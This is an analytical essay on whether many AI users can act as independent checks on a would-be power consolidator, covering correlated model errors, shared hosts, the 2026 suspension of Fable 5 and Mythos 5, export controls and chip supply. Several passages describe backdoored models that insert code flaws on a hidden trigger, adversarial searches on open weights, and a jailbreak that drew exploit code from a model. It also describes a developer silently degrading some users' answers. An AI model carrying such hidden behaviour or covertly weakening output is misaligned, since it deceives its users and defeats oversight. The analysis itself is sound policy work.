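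Rivals can end up with the same model without anyone planning it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm may have to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own ranking would have given an independent judgment. Under two fairly natural conditions, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that there is always a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

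*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the total loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. This is reassuring for hiring, where a firm that makes a poor choice can hire again. For rivals of a consolidator, the incentive described in the theory matters more. Each state has good reason to use the best model it can get, so all of them may come to depend on one developer even if every government would prefer more variety.

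Some shared components seem to matter more than others. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested its "component-sharing hypothesis", that systems with common parts will tend to fail the same people. It divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate that unrelated failures would produce, so a ratio above 1 means that failures cluster. Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a base model, which each user then adapts to a task, raised it only sometimes.

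The most serious challenge to these findings is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), co-written by one of the leaderboard study's researchers and one of the two theorists. It points out that two unrelated students will both miss the hard questions on a test. The paper reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained, and models clustered by developer rather than by skill in mathematics or reading.

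However, their method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. Jo and his co-authors showed that this can happen with OpenAI's models, which seemed unrelated when analysed alone but not when other companies' models were added for comparison. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any correlation. The Helm data are therefore not enough to establish whether the models share blind spots.

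If 20 states all miss a flaw in their networks, they are equally exposed to rivals whether they missed it because they used the same model or because it is very hard to find. The cause does affect the remedy, since a different model could reveal a shared blind spot but would not help with a flaw that is hard for every model to find.

### How many rivals a thousand users amount to

Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent members that would be worth as much as a group of correlated ones. It goes back to a 1965 book on survey sampling by Leslie Kish. If a group has *n* members and the average correlation between any two is *r*, the effective number is

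*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of *n* independent, equally noisy estimates has 1/*n* of the variance of a single estimate. When the estimates are correlated, fewer of their errors cancel, so the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, and the effective number is *n* divided by that factor. It is *n* with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation. For a thousand members with a correlation of 0.3, it is about 3.3. A million members would have almost the same effective number, because it can never exceed 1/*r*.

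Several researchers have recently applied the formula to AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs, each already labelled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% if the models had voted independently.

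*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping data. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) asked five models which software packages deal with encryption. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of three companies' models on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

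| Study | Group | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 models | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *Preference Optimization* | 10 agents on one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last figure in the table is the formula applied to Spiro's correlation. In the shopping study, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. If a thousand organisations were split evenly among three families with these correlations, their effective number would be about 2.5. If they all used one family it would be 1.9, and if each used a different family it would be 2.9. So by this measure the thousand organisations are equivalent to fewer than three independent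 ones, and extra models would add little.

Using different brands did not help much in Kohli's test either. The three most closely correlated pairs of models were all from different companies, including Claude with Gemini and Mistral with DeepSeek. Kohli also checked whether difficulty explained the shortfall in accuracy, measuring it by how much the human labellers disagreed rather than by the models' own answers. Difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall. People were not independent either, since a panel of ten had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same tests.

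The effective number measures how much a group's combined judgment improves on one person's judgment. It doesn't measure how many members could refuse an order, so it shouldn't be treated as a count of actors. For human forecasters, Spiro cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, a thousand people would also have an effective number of 3.3, but they would still be a thousand people.

The formula also doesn't give the chance that at least one rival succeeds. Take the 20 rivals from the earlier calculation, who each have a 10% chance of stopping an attempt at permanent rule. With a correlation of 0.3, their effective number is 3, and the chance that at least one of three independent rivals succeeds is 27%. But suppose the correlation arises because all 20 succeed or fail together 30% of the time and act independently the rest of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds would then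 be 64%. A different pattern of dependence with the same average correlation would give a different answer.

The average may also understate the risk, because it comes from ordinary test questions and an opponent would pick the worst ones. Someone who knew which 51 sentence pairs all nine models had failed on could make them fail every time. Open weights make this search easier, since a consolidator can download the model its rivals use and search privately for a message that makes it misbehave. The same message would probably work against every organisation that ran the model unchanged.

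### Similar answers and similar opinions

Models may steer people towards the same ideas on questions that have no right answer. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models. The models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after the researchers allowed for differences in format.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Average scores for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Alibaba and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so its answers were about as similar to an American model's as to another Chinese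 model's.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same request will look alike on this scale. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang's team had used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and those almost never score highly. Some of the effect survived the stricter comparison, as pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But neither team collected people's answers to the same requests, so the studies can't show how much more alike the models' answers are than people's.

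Different models do sometimes give very similar answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 American models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. They chose time because the earlier study had used it, and its answers were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. They also found that changing the prompt, which any user can do without retraining a model, reliably produced more varied answers.

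Shared political advice could be harmful in a way that a shared metaphor is not. If millions of people asked the same few assistants whether a new emergency law was reasonable, similar answers could weaken the will to resist it in many places at once. None of these studies tested political advice or measured its effect on people.

### Rules and hidden behaviour from the maker

Developers deliberately limit what their models will say. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot became well known for declining to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The US testing centre CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated several times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but anyone who downloads DeepSeek's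 weights can run similar tests.

American developers impose rules too, and these need not be political. Anthropic, for example, had a policy, since abandoned, of silently weakening some answers for users who seemed to be training a competitor. An organisation that switches from an American to a Chinese model therefore swaps one developer's restrictions for another's and, judging by the similarity scores, may notice little difference on everyday requests.

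A refusal is easy to see, but it's much harder to detect a model that answers every question while always leaving out one kind of fact, or describing one government's actions a little more kindly. The rules a developer builds into a model are most dangerous to users' independence when the developer is trying to consolidate power, or answers to someone who is. An opposition movement would be worse off with a model that wrote slightly unpersuasive leaflets than with one that refused to write them, because it could work around the refusal.

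The maker could also hide a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as training a model to write sound computer code unless a request mentions a particular ministry, and then to insert a small flaw. Ordinary testing would not reveal this because the testers would not know what to mention. A model can also pick up a false belief or a bad habit from its training data without its maker noticing. Anyone who adapts the model may pass on either kind of behaviour, and distillation can pass on a teacher model's habits along with its skills.

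Disclosing training data would help people look for such problems, but models that disclose theirs make up a shrinking share of downloads. Many users also get their models from intermediaries. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of developers who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models. If a popular repackager made a harmful change, it would reach everyone who used that version, even those with good reason to trust the original maker.

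A hidden behaviour has weaknesses as a weapon, though. If it depends on a trigger, the consolidator has to get the trigger to the model, which is difficult when the model runs on an isolated network and processes only documents its owner has checked. Using the behaviour also risks exposing it, and a single discovery would warn everyone with the same weights. It would therefore be most useful for one surprise attack, which might be enough if the consolidator needed only a short advantage.

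### One switch for everyone

Rivals that make the same mistakes sometimes fail together, and a shared supplier can make them all fail at a time chosen by whoever is trying to consolidate power.

In the earlier calculation, a 50% chance that one shared failure disabled all 20 rivals cut their chance of stopping a consolidator from 88% to 44%. A host that every rival needed would have the same effect if the consolidator had a 50% chance of controlling it at the time of its attempt. All 20 rivals would then fail 56% of the time, instead of the 12% that independence predicts. The measure that Bommasani and colleagues use is the ratio of these two rates, which would be about 4.6.

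Even with a thousand rivals on the same host, the overall chance would be only 50%. Moving a few of the 20 elsewhere would help more. If four of them ran downloaded models on their own machines, those four would have a 34% chance even when the consolidator controlled the host, and the overall chance would rise from 44% to 61%.

Switches also differ in how quickly they work. A host can cut off a customer within minutes. A software supplier may be able to do it with the next update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. A chip supplier's refusal to sell works slowly, because chips already in a data centre can keep running for years. Unlike a state that lost its host, a state that lost its chip supply would have time to look for allies or another seller.

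This suggests that in a sudden crisis, someone trying to consolidate power would gain less from the concentration of chipmaking in one company than from the concentration of hosted AI in three. Over a decade, the concentration of chipmaking could matter more, because a new host needs only a model and servers to start, while a new maker of leading chips needs years of practice and very expensive factories.

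### Ways for users to become more independent

Anyone with a model's open weights can retrain it. When Bommasani and colleagues adapted an image model and a language model to new tasks, fine-tuning led to less uniform failures than linear probing, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small layer on top of it. Users who fine-tune a shared model can therefore differ more in their mistakes as well as in their purposes.

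Retraining can also remove a maker's rules. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and published the new weights. But Perplexity knew which subjects to look for. Retraining is a much weaker defence against a behaviour that nobody has found, and it doesn't give the user a newer model when the current one becomes out of date.

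Firms and governments can also use several models, but this does more to protect their access than to correct their mistakes. At the error correlations Kohli measured, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent models, and the best single model matched or beat the whole panel. In the shopping study, however, the panel beat every individual member. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so variety need not reduce accuracy, but that standard training often fails to produce this variety without intervention.

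Having several models can greatly improve rivals' access. Suppose each of the 20 rivals could move freely among three hosts, and the consolidator had an independent 50% chance of controlling each host. The consolidator would control all three only 12.5% of the time, and the rivals' overall chance would rise from 44% to 77%. But this benefit could disappear if all three hosts obeyed the same government.

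People who use the same model may still keep their own judgment. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters on Metaculus had begun to copy language models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would have predicted after the launch. This shift was no longer statistically significant once Spiro accounted for both people and models moving towards the truth. The study is weak evidence that people stay independent, since it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and they were much more accurate than the models.

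Spiro found that the pattern of human errors across five subjects closely matched that of AI models even before ChatGPT was released, and suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing. Five subjects are too few to be sure, but if Spiro is right, people would share many mistakes even without shared models.

Users' differing goals are a better reason for optimism. In some of the simulated prediction markets, researchers told a few agents to bet against the truth, and those agents' errors had a correlation of −0.33 with the honest agents' errors. A user's instructions can therefore outweigh much of what similar AI systems have in common. Two hostile armies that used the same model would remain enemies, although they might overlook the same flaw in their defences.

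Shared software is the most familiar example of this. Linux, a free operating system that volunteers and companies develop together, runs on most of the world's servers, including those of rival governments. In October 2024 the project removed several Russian programmers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions, but Russians could still use and change the code they already had. People who have downloaded a model's weights could likewise keep using and changing them if the developer cut them off.

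The comparison is weaker in other respects. Programmers can read Linux's source code, but nobody can yet work out everything a large model might do by reading its weights. Even readable code can hide a threat. In 2024 an engineer investigating slow logins discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. A contributor had hidden it there after about two years of apparently helpful work. An assistant that advises a minister every day could also influence her beliefs and decisions in ways that an operating system cannot.

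By these standards, the thousand organisations are much more independent in their goals than in what they overlook. The number of effective rivals among them is lowest when they rent from the same few hosts, because those hosts then decide whether they can use AI at all.

### How to tell a dependent user from an independent one

An organisation's number of suppliers is a poor guide to its independence, but it could learn more by testing itself in several ways:

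- Disconnect from every AI supplier for a month. An office that rents a hosted model will lose it the same day. One that runs downloaded weights should be able to carry on, unless some of its software has to check a licence online.
- Replace the main model with one from an unrelated maker in another country, and time how long it takes to get back to normal. If it takes a week, no single maker has much power over the organisation. If it takes a year, the present maker does.
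- Compare the wrong answers of the main model and its backup. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement that the two were related. A backup that similar would offer little protection against mistakes.
- Ask about subjects that matter to the likely consolidator, and check the answers against those of well-informed people and of models from the consolidator's opponents. General benchmarks contain few such questions, so a model could score well on them and still be slanted.
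- Have the organisation's own staff change something about how the model behaves and confirm the change with tests they wrote themselves. Staff who cannot do this will depend on someone else to repair any hidden fault they discover.
- List everyone who could order or pressure each supplier to stop. A European bank that uses three hosted models from three American companies may look well protected, but a single government could tell all three to cut it off.

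## Whether wide access to AI can be taken back

In June 2026, one US government order cut off all users of two of the world's most capable AI models in a single evening. Most other access to AI would be harder to end. A bank that has saved an open model on its own servers can keep using it without anyone's permission, although it will depend on a supplier for new chips when its own wear out.

| Layer of access | Who can end it | How fast | What the user keeps |
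|---|---|---|---|
| An account with the model's maker | The maker, or a government that can give it orders | Minutes to hours | Nothing from that model |
| An open model on a rented server | The host, or a government that can give it orders | Hours, unless another host offers the same model | The weights, if the user saved a copy |
| Weights on the user's own machines | Someone who can seize the machines or punish their owner | Slowly, one user at a time | Usually everything |
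| Chips and power | Chip sellers, their governments and the local power supplier | Minutes for power, years for chips already installed | The chips, until they fail |
| Newer models | Developers and their governments | From the next release onwards | Every model already downloaded |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in early June. They share an underlying model, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

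Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an export control directive on 12 June. The directive suspended access to Fable 5 and one other model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way of checking its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

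A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter the first known use of US export controls against a specific frontier model.

Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reason. It believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer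 can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release.

Anthropic was defending its own product, and ITPro's account makes the jailbreak sound more serious than Anthropic's does. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 look for software flaws and produce working attacks on them. According to both accounts, other models could do much the same. Anthropic did not deny that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, and a letter with no technical details did not meet that standard.

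The government first let trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, then revoked the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*). Access began to return on 1 July (Moon 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for the government to ask. It blocked most uses of Amazon's technique by passing suspicious requests to a weaker model, and accepted that this would sometimes catch harmless ones. It also promised the government earlier access to models that could affect national security, and information about jailbreaks and misuse. The suspension ended in less than three weeks, but it gave officials a continuing role in Anthropic's later releases.

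Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that might call the two models, because some tools switch to a developer's newest model automatically. It also suggested identifying employees who were foreign nationals. Users soon had an alternative in GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released on 13 June, a day after the shutdown, as R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argued that refusing legitimate foreign customers would only send them to competitors.

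Soon after the American order, Chinese officials were discussing limits of their own. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models (CNAS, 2026). The American order may or may not have prompted those meetings. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, a commentary in the Indian Express, later compared the two governments' actions and concluded that both AI superpowers now want control over technology on which other countries rely.

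The suspension is a clear counterexample to the fifth premise of the counterweight argument, that nobody can withdraw rivals' access to AI. But it was clumsy. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so American businesses lost access too, which must have added to the pressure to lift the order. If hosts and their customers start recording users' nationality, as lawyers now advise some of them to do, a government could cut off foreigners without affecting its own citizens. The next suspension might then meet less resistance at home and last longer.

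The US government also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, days before it lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET.

### Open models on rented and private machines

A customer who rents an open model from a hosting company can move to another host if the first one drops it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that such hosts may offer support, security controls and contractual protection that a company would lack if it ran the model itself. But a contract offers little protection against a government. Z.ai sells its models through several clouds, including Amazon's, and a US government order could end its sales on Amazon's within a day. The order would not directly bind hosts in Europe or Asia, but most of them run on American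 chips, so the US government could let them buy more only if they cooperate.

Once a user has copied a model's weights to a private machine, neither the developer nor the host has a technical way to get them back. The machine that runs them doesn't have to contact the developer, every copy works as well as the original, and nobody keeps a list of who has one. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing a model from download sites would have no practical effect because copies would remain online.

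Governments can still punish people for using the file. On 20 October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove all DeepSeek products. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the order also covers tools that others have built on DeepSeek's open code, and companies selling to the government must keep DeepSeek out of their operations. A contractor running DeepSeek's weights on an offline computer would therefore have to stop, even though DeepSeek could not switch the model off or read what the contractor typed.

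This was much narrower than the ban on Chinese open models that some American officials had reportedly considered in July. The administration had also considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The technology companies' 24 July open letter asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", which ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, identified as its main request. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who did not sign the letter, also opposed a ban, partly because the people he feared most were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

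Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the United States had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their makers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Zhou expected narrower measures, including technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchases, and support for American open models. The DeepSeek order five days later fitted that expectation. China's Commerce Ministry protested that the United States was suppressing Chinese companies in the name of national security. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the order in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) as covering Chinese AI companies in general, but Steptoe points out that it applies only to DeepSeek. The United States had still not imposed a general ban by early December.

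*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, examines what a ban on downloadable AI models would look like, whether it could be enforced, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. How well a ban could be enforced depends on whom it targets. Download sites would be the easiest target, since there are few large ones, but users could get the same files from foreign sites or from each other. A ban on using the models would probably work on banks and hospitals, which have auditors and a lot to lose. It would hardly work on hobbyists, and would have no legal force over foreign governments.

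So a domestic ban would weaken the consolidator's opponents at home much more than its rivals abroad. Firms, universities and opposition parties would have to give up the models or use them secretly, and an organisation that must hide its AI can't easily use it to run a large public campaign. A foreign state would lose only the help of American companies that improve and host the same models.

### Chips, power and location

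*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Advanced chips are the most obvious one. But someone who already has the chips can keep using them, and an eight-chip machine large enough to run Kimi K3 draws roughly 14 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply. A data centre with 100,000 chips, however, needs about as much electricity as a city, so whoever controls the local grid could shut it down at once.

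The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers legally avoided this by renting chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule against the practice. The rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries face the same limit. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

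The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives 330, apparently because it counts a newer chip with more than twice the power. The limit would allow a lot of inference, since 750 H100s could run 39 copies of Kimi K3 at 19 chips each, and each copy can serve many people at once.

Training a large model on 750 H100s would be slow, however. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, 750 of them would take about seven months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. They would take about two years to do 2 × 10²⁵, which is roughly the most used for any Chinese model released by October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future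 of Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on Epoch's figures. The limit also applies to linked data centres, so a developer could not get around it by joining small sites together. A developer could still rent from unconnected sites, but that would make a single training run much harder.

The rule also affects countries that are not its target. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department considers smuggling likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report on their chips. In those five countries, American cloud companies can therefore now get chips more easily than local ones. A Malaysian ministry might be able to rent plenty of AI but have less chance of owning the machines that run it.

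The rule took effect on 19 November. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), in guidance published on 1 December the department set a deadline of 17 February 2027 for operators who already serve Chinese customers and promised to consider each request separately. How much the rule restricts will depend on how many licences officials grant.

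A government could also check where chips are after their sale. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip takes at least 30 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. A slow reply might only mean that the network is congested, but a long series of slow replies would justify an inspection.

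This would help against smuggling but not against remote use, since a chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if all its customers were in Beijing. It also wouldn't stop a chip from working. For that, the maker would need to design chips that shut down unless someone renewed a licence. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 because they suspected its H20 chips had hidden controls, and Nvidia denied putting back doors or kill switches in its products. Chips that needed regular permission to run would greatly help a consolidator. Control over chips would go from the slowest way of taking AI away from rivals to one of the fastest, and a rival who had stored both weights and chips would be no safer than one with a hosted account.

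### The supply of newer models

A consolidator who can't take back old models can still try to stop new ones from arriving, for example by making distillation harder. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million requests to Claude that it linked to suspected distillation, according to Reuters' *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, compared with the 16 million exchanges it had reported in February. Anthropic has since stopped users from editing a conversation's history, because, as Zhou explains, such edits were a way to get the model to reveal its reasoning. OpenAI said it had disrupted a similar effort and tied part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that its progress came from distillation.

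Defences against distillation don't work well unless every leading developer adopts them. A Reuters source said Moonshot now distils more from Google's and Meta's models because Claude and ChatGPT have become harder to distil. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would hurt Chinese developers sooner than losing access to rented chips would, because they use distilled data to refine existing models. He expected the loss of rented chips to do more damage to the long training runs behind their next flagship models.

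Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but by late that month it was behind schedule, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027, according to a VOA report citing Reuters. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These reports rely on unnamed sources, and a company that is late for other reasons might blame Washington.

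A longer wait between releases would matter even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a country relies on one developer whose open models are five months behind the frontier at release. If a new one arrives every six months, the country's best model is never more than 11 months behind. With a year between releases, it can be up to 17 months behind. If the frontier doubles in capability every six months, as one study found for cyber tasks, the leader's greatest advantage rises from 3.6 to 7.1 times. If the developer stopped releasing models altogether, the advantage would be about 28 times two years after its last release.

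A model file that nobody can delete still loses value, even though it works as well as it did on the first day. Its owner can slow the decline by training the model further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but would eventually need a better base model, which very few organisations can make.

In Transpacifica's judgment, Chinese developers make nearly all the up-to-date open models, so China's government is best placed to end the supply. On 16 October, its Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk, developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten on some public measure. By then, only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had reached two trillion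 parameters, and none had reached 10²⁶ calculations. The ranking test is much broader because it covers measures such as safety and amount of use as well as general performance.

The ministry promised to exempt technology already in the public domain and to grant automatic licences for open-source releases. Under an automatic licence, exports can go ahead once the developer has registered them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Customers abroad could keep using Chinese models through hosted access without a licence. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but a temporary requirement to register exports began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised list takes effect.

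CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argued that China was not shutting off the supply but was making clear that it could. A commentator in The Indian Express noted that the draft does not restrict hosted access, which keeps foreigners dependent on a Chinese company, but requires a licence for weights, which would make them independent. That is a good reason to doubt that safety is the only motive. The ministry says it is concerned that criminals or hostile groups could use the technology to attack critical systems, but they could do some of the same harm with a hosted model.

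Any limit on new Chinese weights would affect countries far beyond China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it was released in March, which received money from a government programme and turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen as its base. Both countries would keep their current models but might need a new base for the next ones.

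### Encryption and typewriters

Governments have tried to restrict tools for private communication before, with mixed results. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad without a licence could be a crime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charging him. His supporters also published the program's source code as a printed book, because the export rules did not cover books. People abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

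American companies could still sell encryption abroad if they weakened it, usually by using 40-bit keys. There are only about a trillion of these, and in 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one using spare time on academic computers. Foreign firms sold stronger products. By 1999, a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government gave up most of the export controls in January 2000.

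The attempt to keep encryption from foreigners failed, and people usually remember it that way, but it did delay the use of strong encryption in ordinary software for most of a decade. Some effects lasted longer. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old weakened keys, because the code for them was still there. The policy might have been good enough for someone who needed foreigners to have poor encryption for eight years.

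A 1983 decree by Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania required typewriter owners to register their machines with the police and supply a sample of their type. Each machine's letters had small irregularities, so the police could compare an anonymous leaflet with the samples and find the typewriter's owner. They could also refuse permission to own a typewriter to people they considered a danger to the state.

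The decree made it riskier to produce leaflets, but it didn't stop foreign radio. Many Romanians listened to Radio Free Europe, which broadcast from Munich, where the Romanian police could not close it down. Typewriter registration had probably helped to keep organised opposition weak, but when protests spread in December 1989, the army changed sides and the government fell within days.

Anyone can copy model weights, as with PGP, but chips are more like typewriters. They are harder to hide than typewriters because a useful number of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and uses a lot of electricity. One company also makes nearly all of the best chips, whereas typewriters came from many factories. A government that registered chips and checked their location would therefore have a better chance of knowing who could run a powerful model than Ceaușescu had of knowing who owned a typewriter.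 If AI also replaced soldiers, that government might not fall as his did, when the army turned against him.

### How much time a consolidator needs

A consolidator needs to keep its rivals weak only until it reaches lock-in escape velocity, the point after which it can use each period of safety to secure a longer one, so it doesn't have to erase every copy of every model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an argument that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI once innovation has spread around the world. This is a reasonable criticism of a policy meant to keep one country ahead indefinitely, but a consolidator might need only enough time to reach escape velocity.

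A second supplier can shorten that time. After the Fable 5 shutdown, users could have a weaker Chinese alternative within a day. The American Conservative argues that restrictions can work for a while but encourage other suppliers, who then tend to stay. Something similar may be happening with chips. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told NPR that U.S. chip controls give Chinese chipmakers their entire home market (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*).

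But chips have taken much longer to replace than models. After four years of American controls, Chinese chipmakers still couldn't meet demand at home, let alone supply anyone else. The consultant Paul Triolo told NPR that this could start to change in 2027, and he told VOA that the year would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have been working with Huawei on its chips. So for now, China can quickly make up for losing an American model but not for losing American chips.

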